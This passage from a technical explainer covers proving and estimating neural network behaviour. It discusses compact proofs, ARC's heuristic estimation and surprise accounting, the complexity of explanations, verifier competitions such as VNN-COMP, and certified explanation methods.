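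The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations and gives the exact accuracy.

A much shorter proof treats the attention, copying and direct paths separately. If the model answers correctly on (12, 40, 12, 7) and (25, 40, 25, 7), then it also answers correctly on the earlier example, (12, 40, 25, 7). This is because, again ignoring position, a wrong answer's lead over 40 has the same sign as a sum with one term for each number in the sequence. Replacing whichever of 12 and 25 has the smaller term with the other cannot decrease this sum. So if a wrong answer led on (12, 40, 25, 7), it would also lead on at least one of the other two sequences.

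The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the maximum, the last number and one other. It assumes the least favourable order each time. The number of combinations is on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the check takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations. This *cubic* proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent. That is 4.6 percentage points below the model's actual accuracy, because the proof has to count as errors many sequences that the model gets right.

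Shorter proofs cannot check every combination of three numbers. They rely on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. Numbers well below the maximum all get little attention, so the program groups them and assumes the worst case for the group. One such proof takes about 2²¹ operations (2 million) but guarantees only 70.2 per cent.

Even that figure depends on how the proof groups terms before bounding them. Suppose a score is the sum of f and g, where f is 0 in case A and 10 in case B, and g is within 1 of 10 in case A and within 1 of 0 in case B. The sum is never below 9. A program that minimizes f and g separately gets a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1, because it combines f from case A with g from case B. If it first moves g's average for each case into f, then f is 10 in both cases and what remains of g is at least −1, so the bound is 10 − 1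 = 9. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Paths treated separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Attention also reduced to one pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Attention treated more cheaply still | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The last two proofs use more of the explanation but don't save operations at this size. Gross and colleagues could not find a way to bound the copying path with less computation, so every proof still had to multiply out that path's matrices. They think this is partly because they do not fully understand how the model does the copying.

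The advantage over brute force grows with K. The team trained 604 more models for other values of K. For K = 20, trying every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4 per cent on average in under two minutes.

### Length, tightness and faithfulness

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 shorter ones. Across these strategies, shorter proofs gave looser bounds.

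Shorter proofs also used more understanding. The measure of understanding counts the values that someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour, assuming the explanation's general structure is right, so a lower count means more understanding. Brute force leaves about a billion values, because each of the 17 million sequences has 64 scores. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave 4,000 to 8,000. Some correlation between this count and proof length is unavoidable, since a proof has to process every value that the explanation does not supply.

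The evidence about faithfulness is more independent, because it compares different models under the same proof strategy. Some of the shorter proofs assume that the size of the number alone accounts for the attention scores. Proofs of about the same length gave tighter bounds for models that fitted this assumption more closely. In the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds.

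### Small errors that add up

The one-pattern description of attention is very accurate, because the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a short proof is meant to avoid calculating the full product. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless.

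This gets worse with depth. A hundred errors of size 1 with unrelated signs typically add up to about 10, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 100. If the same thing happens in three successive layers, the typical error is about 1,000 and the allowance is a million.

Gross and colleagues call these *compounding structureless errors* and consider them a key obstacle. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why the errors stay small. If so, better interpretability would not help, because there would be no such reason to find.

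### Rival explanations of a group-operation network

Compact proofs have also helped to compare explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs of inputs. Earlier researchers had explained such networks in two ways. Chughtai and colleagues said that the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them, while Stander and colleagues said that each neuron tests for membership in a set, such as all the rearrangements that move object 2 to position 5.

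Wu and colleagues proposed a third account, which combines elements of the first two. In it, the neurons' weights come from a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and the rearrangements only permute these vectors. The score of a possible answer then depends only on how it differs from the correct one, so running an idealized network of this kind on a single pair of inputs is enough to check it.

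Their proof has four steps:

1. Build the idealized network from the explanation.
2. Find a lower bound on the correct answer's lead in the idealized network.
3. For each pair of inputs, find an upper bound on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the difference.

On 100 trained networks, the proofs based on sets gave a bound of 0 per cent every time. The set-based account specifies when a neuron's input should be near zero but not how large it is otherwise, so the proofs had to assume the worst case. The new account gave an average bound of 50.4 per cent and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

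About half of the networks in that average got a bound near 100 per cent, and most of the others got 0. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that 45 per cent did not fit the new account, for example because some of the neurons it requires were missing. The average bound for the rest was 91.7 per cent. The failed proofs exposed a gap that the researchers might otherwise have missed.

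Experiments on the networks' internals were less effective at distinguishing right accounts from wrong ones. Stander and colleagues had used interventions to support the set-based account. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which that account could not be right, and the results again favored it.

A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of 0 per cent is only weak evidence against one, because the low bound may come from how someone translated the informal account into a proof. Wu and colleagues accept that some of their worst-case assumptions for the set-based account may have been unnecessarily harsh.

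### Modular addition as numerical integration

The max-of-K model has no MLP, which is usually the hardest part of a transformer to explain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyses a 512-neuron MLP in a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. Earlier work had shown that the network represents numbers as angles and that the MLP doubles an angle, but it had established the doubling by running the network on every input.

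Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like a thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here φ runs from −π to π, a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

The explanation leads to a bound because the error of a sum of rectangles depends on how wide they are and how steep the curve is. The program reads the widths from the weights. The curve is never steeper than a slope of 2, whatever a, b and c are, so one short calculation covers all inputs.

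In the main model, the proved bound on the error was 48 to 70 per cent of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. The bound is loose because it does not account for errors cancelling between neighbouring rectangles. It also covers only the approximation error, so it does not prove that the network adds correctly.

The researchers then trained 150 more models. In 100 of the 151, every neuron used matching frequencies for its input and output. In those 100 models, the integral described 82 per cent of the frequencies well. For these frequencies, the median proved bound on the error was 40 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a naive bound.

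*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any causal account of how a network works, since the bound measures the account's accuracy and the proof's length measures its simplicity. The proofs described here cover only one-layer networks and tasks with an exact mathematical definition. Gross and colleagues present the method as a measure of understanding, and leave open whether anyone can understand a large model well enough to apply the method to it.

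### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on max-of-K, thinks that proofs about large networks are a dead end. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives two connected reasons. A proof has to account for every way parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. It is also very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros.

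Mathematicians still expect a tenth of the digits to be zeros, because they know of no reason for any digit to be more common than the others. ARC calls this kind of reasoning the *presumption of independence*, which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. A *heuristic explanation* applies this reasoning to a network. It gives a best estimate based on the structure found so far and assumes the rest behaves like noise, so a later discovery can overturn the estimate.

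Interpretability researchers already reason like this. If a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later curve detector, they assume no third neuron cancels the signal, unless they find one that does. A proof would have to show that no such neuron exists.

For max-of-K, ARC produced a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

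### Surprise accounting

Without proof length and tightness, ARC needed another way to grade explanations. Its answer is *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits how surprising a behaviour is:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a correct guess about a coin toss counts as 1 bit. The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation has to include. The second measures how unlikely the network's behavior would be given only the explanation.

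ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. The top and bottom halves use the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is a coin toss, for a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR costs 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. The table continues the calculation:

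| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

On its own, the pattern of NOT gates removes barely more surprise than describing it adds. Together with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it means that the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half, so the output has the form "A or not A", which is always true. Only this final explanation is a proof, but the two before it still account for more than half of the original surprise.

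ARC therefore considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into producing the network. ARC's *AlgZoo* applies this definition to tiny networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. A network with 10 weights handles lists of two numbers and makes about one error in 13,000. ARC explained it with about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the selection that training applied. ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights. In a network with 432 weights, which handles lists of ten, ARC identified neurons that keep track of maximums but could not use this finding to estimate the network's accuracy well.

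### Competing with random sampling

Surprise is difficult to calculate, and ARC has increasingly used a more practical test. The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is usually to run it on random inputs and average the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that a suitable explanation always makes it possible to estimate the average at least as accurately from the network's structure, in the same computing time. For example, an estimate that takes as much computing time as 10,000 runs should have no more error on average than the mean output on 10,000 random inputs.

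The method can run the network on some inputs, but it cannot assume that other inputs behave similarly. Suppose an explanation implies that the average output is 0, but 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as about 1. A *mechanistic* estimate changes the value for only those 100 inputs, so with n input bits the estimated average becomes 100/2ⁿ. It can approach 1 only if the explanation includes a reason for the other outputs to average about 1 too.

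The approach should help most with rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, but someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

In May 2026, ARC reported success for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate a network's average output without running it. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution of the activations at each layer in turn. For example, if the sum going into a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives the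 neuron's average output as 0.40. The method also tracks how neurons vary together and, for more precision, how far their distribution departs from a bell curve.

For a network with n neurons per layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small ε. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling did. It did particularly well on rare events, where its error was sometimes below 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could detect with a similar amount of computation.

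ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimized them for real hardware. More importantly, the method depends on random weights. Training can make particular departures from a bell curve important, and the method would need advice about which ones to track.

### What an estimate gives up

The bound from a compact proof can understate the true accuracy but never overstate it, whereas an estimate can be too high or too low, and nothing in it shows which. Presuming independence is riskiest where an undiscovered connection would change the estimate most. In the disaster example, if a single unusual input triggers all three failures, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

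The theorem about random networks proves only that the error is small on average over all choices of weights, so the estimate for a particular network may still be far off.

In a compact proof, a false explanation can only loosen the bound, but the estimator in ARC's proposed scheme may have to rely on the explanation being correct. ARC defends this by arguing that a second program would build the explanation during training, and that the whole procedure would be accurate on average over the randomness of training. ARC doesn't expect people to read these explanations, which could be as large as the network and just as hard to understand.

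ARC responds to the problem of hidden connections with a further conjecture that whenever a heuristic estimate fails badly, there is a reason that someone could add to the explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by an ARC researcher, concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe such reasons to an estimator, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

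## What checking costs and how large a network it can reach

ARC turned to estimates because it expects proofs about large networks to need too much computation. Much of that computation comes from the bend in the ReLU function. A neuron is *stable* if it is on for every input in a domain or off for every input, and a verifier can treat it as ordinary arithmetic. An *unstable* neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, so it splits the problem into two cases. Ten unstable neurons give up to 1,024 cases. If all 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

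A verifier can often rule out many cases at once, but probably not always. In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, which places it in a large group of search problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The group also includes 3-SAT, a version of the 2-SAT puzzle with up to three conditions in each clause.

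A ReLU network can encode any 3-SAT puzzle. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause "A or B or not C", the neuron max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C)) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Summing the outputs of one such neuron per clause gives the number of failed clauses. Two more neurons per variable compute max(0, A) − max(0, 2A − 1), which is zero only if A is 0 or 1. The verifier is then asked to prove that every input either fails a clause or has a variable strictly between 0 and 1. Any counterexample is a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast.

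### Complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the work grows with their size. In *polynomial time*, or P, doubling the size multiplies the work by no more than a fixed factor. The harder classes correspond to different questions that someone might ask about the admissions classifier with four yes-or-no features:

- *NP*: is there a rejected applicant who passed the exam and has good grades? One example settles it, and an example is quick to check.
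- *co-NP*: does everyone who is a first-time applicant, passed the exam and has good grades get in? One example can refute this, but a "yes" has to cover everyone.
- *Σ₂ᵖ*: are there two features that guarantee admission? This combines a search for a pair with a claim about every applicant who shares it.
- *#P*: how many of the eight possible applicants with work experience get in? The answer is five, but finding it takes a count.

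A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe that none of these four classes has such a method, but nobody has proved it.

Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed measuring how interpretable a type of model is by how hard its explanations are to compute. Their main results, for models with yes-or-no features, are:

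| Question about one prediction | Linear classifier | Decision diagram | Multilayer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest features to change for a different prediction | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient feature set | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of ways to fill in the other features that keep the prediction | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

The second question is easy for a linear classifier because its features don't interact. Suppose the classifier accepts an input when 4x1 + 3x2 + 2x3 + x4 is at least 5. With all four features at 1, the score is 10, so the input stays accepted as long as the score drops by at most 5. If only x1 is fixed, the score can drop by 6, which is too much, and fixing any other single feature allows a larger drop. If x1 and x2 are both fixed, the score can drop by only 3, so these two form a smallest sufficient set.

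For a decision diagram, checking one set of features is quick, but the number of candidate sets grows exponentially with the number of features. For a neural network, even checking one set is hard. The deletion algorithm avoids the search over sets by finding a subset-minimal set, which is not necessarily the smallest, but it still needs a hard check for each feature.

In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) describe results of this kind as rigorous evidence that neural networks are less interpretable than decision trees. That holds for how hard it is to compute an explanation, but an explanation that is easy to compute can still be too long to read. For example, the smallest sufficient set for a linear classifier with 10,000 features may contain several thousand of them. The table also doesn't give a single ranking of models, since linear classifiers are easier than decision diagrams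 on the second question and harder on the third.

### Weaker guarantees can be harder to find

In the worst case, finding a small set of features that fixes the prediction for 95 per cent of inputs is harder than finding one that fixes it for all inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, proved that the 95 per cent problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that combines a search with a count for each candidate and contains every problem in Σ₂ᵖ. Random sampling can estimate the percentage for one candidate set, but the search over sets remains.

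Probabilities also undermine the deletion algorithm, which relies on a sufficient set staying sufficient when features are added. The classifier rejects 10 of the 16 possible applicants (62.5 per cent), but only three of the eight with good grades (37.5 per cent). For the rejected applicant whose only strength is good grades, holding that one additional feature fixed therefore makes rejection less likely.

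This cannot happen on average over all applicants. Two applicants picked at random get the same decision 53 per cent of the time. If they also have the same grades, the figure rises to 66 per cent, and no further shared feature can lower it. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) use such properties to unify many of the earlier results. They show that some explanations of a model's overall behaviour can be computed in polynomial time with guarantees, even though simplified versions of the same task are NP-hard for a single prediction.

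Restricting the domain to realistic inputs can also increase the computation needed. Amir and colleagues suppose that a second model, a detector, decides which inputs are realistic. A set S of input features is then sufficient if every input that matches the original on S and passes the detector gets the same prediction. In their example, a decision tree distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1, and finding a subset-minimal explanation takes polynomial time without the detector. But recognizing every realistic image of a 0 or a 1 may require a deep neural network. A counterexample must then be an image that this network accepts, and searching for one makes the task NP-hard. Amir and colleagues proved that, in general, the detector dominates the computational complexity. The guarantee also covers only the inputs that the detector accepts, which in practice approximate the real range of images.

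### Shapley values and smallest circuits

Computing exact Shapley values for a neural network can be as hard as counting the inputs it assigns to each class, which is a #P-complete problem. By completeness, the axiom that made the scores attractive, the Shapley values for an input add up to its output minus the average output over all inputs. For the same rejected applicant, the four values add up to −0.375 before rounding. The applicant's output is 0, so the average is 0.375, and the classifier admits 6 of the 16 applicants. A fast method for computing exact Shapley values for every network would therefore also give a fast way to count the inputs in each class. For decision trees, by contrast, Amir and colleagues report polynomial-time methods.

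Finding a circuit involves the same kind of search as finding a sufficient feature set, because a network with m components has 2ᵐ possible circuits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of the task for multilayer networks and found that many were intractable, some even when an approximate answer was enough. More modest goals were tractable, which is one reason to accept a quasi-minimal circuit instead of insisting on the smallest.

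Neither sampled attributions nor heuristic circuits escape these results. They are fast because they don't compute the exact answer.

### What the hardness results leave open

Under the standard assumptions of complexity theory, no method can check every network quickly. This is a worst-case theorem, so it doesn't establish how often trained networks are hard to check. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce networks like them.

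Even networks that encode logic puzzles can be checked when they are small. The 2026 verification competition included 100 of them, built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and allowed about 100 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues report that four of the 13 tools answered every one correctly.

How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the network's weights compute its outputs. ReluSplitter, a program from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that it gives exactly the same outputs but has more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

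### Bound propagation and branching

Most leading verifiers avoid listing the cases. They compute bounds on the neurons layer by layer and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. Two neurons are enough to show how. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let

- p = max(0, x)
- q = max(0, x + 0.5)
- y = 0.1 + q − p

The claim is that y is always positive. Both neurons are unstable.

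Tracking only each neuron's range is too loose here, as it was for the small two-input network. The ranges allow p = 1 and q = 0, which gives only the bound y ≥ −0.9, even though q is never smaller than p.

*Linear bound propagation* keeps the connection to x. If the sum z going into a neuron ranges from l (below zero) to u (above zero), then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. Here p is at most (x + 1)/2, and q is at least α(x + 0.5). With α = 1, this gives y ≥ 0.5x + 0.1, which is lowest at x = −1, where it equals −0.4. With α = 0.5 the terms in x cancel, and y ≥ −0.15 for every x. This is the best bound that any choice of slope can give here, and it still doesn't prove the claim.

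The verifier then *branches* on p:

1. If x is at least 0, both neurons are on, so y = 0.1 + x + 0.5 − x = 0.6.
2. If x is at most 0, then p = 0 and y = 0.1 + q, which is at least 0.1.

Both cases succeed, so the claim holds for the whole domain. In a larger network, a case that fails is split again on another neuron, and each split can tighten the bounds on all later neurons. The aim is to prove most cases after a few splits. Otherwise, the number of cases doubles at each level and the check runs out of time.

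The verifier α,β-CROWN works this way. It tunes the slopes automatically, builds the conditions from each split into the bounds, and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor. Comparing it with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, shows how much branching adds. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never branches. It proved 54 properties on ACAS Xu, and α,β-CROWN proved 139.

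### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP runs every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first of seven tools, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It won again in 2026, when the main track had 467 networks and 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the questions, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

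These are its results on some of the 2026 benchmarks. The time limits are per question.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, mostly binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
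| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The original proofs for ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved every property of it. Some of those properties let only one pixel change, and others let all of them change. The vision transformers were much harder, though they have only about 1/2,000 as many parameters. Their attention layers multiply varying quantities together and use functions other than ReLU, so the bounds are looser. Another entry, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but the benchmark's designers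 had removed nearly all questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier.

The share of unsolved questions also overstates how often verification fails, because the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks leave out properties that a simple method could already prove. A less selective test checked 10,000 properties on each of six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5 per cent of the properties. The rate was 6.6 per cent for one CIFAR-10 classifier and 14.3 per cent for a wider version of the same network.

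Most domains in the competition are small. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. *Verifying Explanations for Neural Networks*, a University of Waterloo thesis, calls verified regions minuscule compared with the whole input space, and attributes this partly to the usual definition of robustness as well as to slow tools. A domain can be wide when the network has few inputs. Several controllers in the 2026 competition had two to six inputs, and the proofs covered every state within the stated bounds.

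Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect, a category that includes missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from ordinary searches. Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe produced in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second and gave none. Having no incorrect answers is good evidence that a program is sound, but doesn't prove it. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

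### Explaining through a smaller network

Each question in the competition requires one proof, while an explanation can require hundreds or thousands. An image for VGG-16 has 50,176 pixels. If the deletion algorithm tried each pixel once and every check used the full 20 minutes, one explanation would take almost two years. For this reason, provable explanations have been limited to smaller networks than verification itself.

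Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the computation needed for checking by working on an *abstract network* with fewer neurons. Their program removes groups of neurons that behave alike in the domain, then adds to the next layer the full range of what those neurons could have contributed. The abstract network therefore outputs a range of scores for each class, which always contains the original network's score. If the lowest score of the predicted class is above the highest score of every other class, the features are sufficient for the original network too.

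If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, so the program looks for a counterexample in the abstract network and tests it on the original network. If the prediction changes there, the feature has to stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the removal was too coarse, and the program *refines* the abstract network by restoring some neurons.

The paper illustrates this with a network that has three input features and predicts class 2. The ranges are simplified, but they show the pattern:

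| Features held | Hidden neurons | Class 1 | Class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | all three merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | proof |
| 3 | all three merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | unknown |
| 3 | two merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | proof |

The coarse network is enough to drop feature 1, but dropping feature 2 takes the finer one.

In the experiments, the program began with 10 per cent of the neurons and added another 10 per cent at each refinement. It settled most pixels before it needed the full network. These are the average times for one explanation, with the approximate sizes that follow from the published layer dimensions:

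| Network | Weights | Radius | Full network only | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 400,000 | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2 million | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB | 600,000 | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

Given enough time, the methods with and without abstraction reach the same explanation. Under a time limit, abstraction gives a smaller one. After 10,000 seconds on a traffic sign, the explanations averaged 231 of 1,024 pixels with abstraction and 502 without it.

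Abstraction roughly halved the time but doesn't change how that time grows. A traffic sign still took almost three hours, and the CIFAR-10 proofs covered changes of only about a quarter of one brightness level. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its features were sufficient for only 25 per cent of the digits, 17 per cent of the traffic signs and 3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. But sampling can also be slow. Another heuristic, SIS (sufficient input subsets), took 323 seconds per digit, longer than the proof, and its features were sufficient for 22 per cent of the digits.

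### FAME

The deletion algorithm has to pick an order for the features and check them one at a time. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many features at once. Checking each feature separately would not justify this, because two pixels that are each irrelevant alone can still change the prediction together.

FAME gets around the problem by using the linear bounds as a budget. For each rival class i, the verifier computes a linear upper bound on that class's lead over the predicted class c. Let b_i be the value of this bound at the original image, which is negative if the bound is useful. Let c_ij be the most that pixel j can add to it. Freeing a set A of pixels is safe if, for every rival class i,

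b_i + Σ over j in A of c_ij ≤ 0

Finding the largest such set is a knapsack problem, in which each pixel uses up part of a budget for every rival class. One of the paper's examples has a budget of 10 for class 1 and 20 for class 2:

| Pixel | Cost for class 1 | Cost for class 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

A greedy program frees pixel 3 first and then pixel 1. Freeing pixel 2 as well would bring the total for class 1 to 12, so pixel 2 stays in the explanation. In tests, the greedy choice came close to the exact solution of the knapsack problem and took much less time.

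The bounds are loose if every pixel may vary, so FAME computes them for inputs in which at most m pixels change, and frees no more than m. It then lets the freed pixels vary, along with a limited number of the others, recomputes the bounds and repeats. At the end it tests the remaining pixels individually. The result is an *abstract minimal explanation*, which is provably sufficient but minimal only relative to these bounds.

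Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, an improved version of VeriX that uses the exact solver Marabou:

| Network | VERIX+: pixels, time | FAME: pixels, time |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280, 14 s | 225, 9 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160, 57 s | 122, 6 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313, 56 s | 333, 5 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338, 185 s | 322, 7 s |

FAME was faster every time and gave smaller explanations on three of the four networks. It can find a smaller explanation than an exact solver does because a different order of deletion leads to a different minimal set. But these networks are tiny; the fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons.

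The main test of scale used ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 classifier with two residual blocks, five convolutional layers and two dense layers. Each colour value could change by up to 2/255. VERIX+ ran out of time or memory on this network. One round of FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor.

Freeing 476 pixels leaves more than half the image in the explanation. The paper also reports an average of 241 freed pixels for the complete method, which would leave three-quarters of the image, and does not explain the difference between the two figures. The experiment shows that a sound explanation of a residual network is possible, but such explanations are still long.

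### Statistical certificates

A larger network comes within reach if the guarantee may fail with a small, known probability. *Randomized smoothing* needs no access to the weights:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Run the network on each copy and take the most common prediction.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower limit p on the true share of noisy copies that get this prediction.

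If p is above one half, the winning prediction cannot change within a distance of

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 0.25 and all 10,000 copies agree. With 99.9 per cent confidence, p is then at least 0.9993, and the radius is 0.25 × 3.2 = 0.8.

The check takes 10,000 runs of the network, however many neurons it has. However, the certificate covers only the *smoothed* classifier, which returns the network's most common answer over noisy copies of the image, and not the original network. The certificate's radius measures the total change to the image. If a change of 0.8 is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a VGG-16 input, each value changes by about half a brightness level, though a single value could change by much more.

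Anani and colleagues applied smoothing to heatmaps in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), a year before their work on certified circuits. Their method computes a heatmap for each noisy copy of an image, marks the highest-scoring pixels in each, and decides each pixel's status by a vote across the copies. The certificate guarantees that a pixel's status in the smoothed heatmap stays the same under small changes to the image. They tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, which are far larger than any network for which anyone has proved a set of pixels sufficient. As with certified circuits, the guarantee covers the explanation's stability but not its faithfulness to the network.

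Some competition entries use statistics for ordinary properties as well. NNV and its successor n2v include a method based on *conformal prediction*, which runs the network on sampled inputs and calculates a range that should, with a stated probability, contain the output for a new sample. This method scales better to large networks and inputs, but the stated probability can be correct even if a rare counterexample falls outside the range.

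SobolBox reports that a property holds if an extensive search finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 the competition's organisers credited it with 204 such answers and scored two of its answers as incorrect, both on a benchmark of image generators. On the same benchmark, it received credit for nine proofs, one more than any sound verifier. The competition's rules accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

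## Changing the network so that its explanation can be proved

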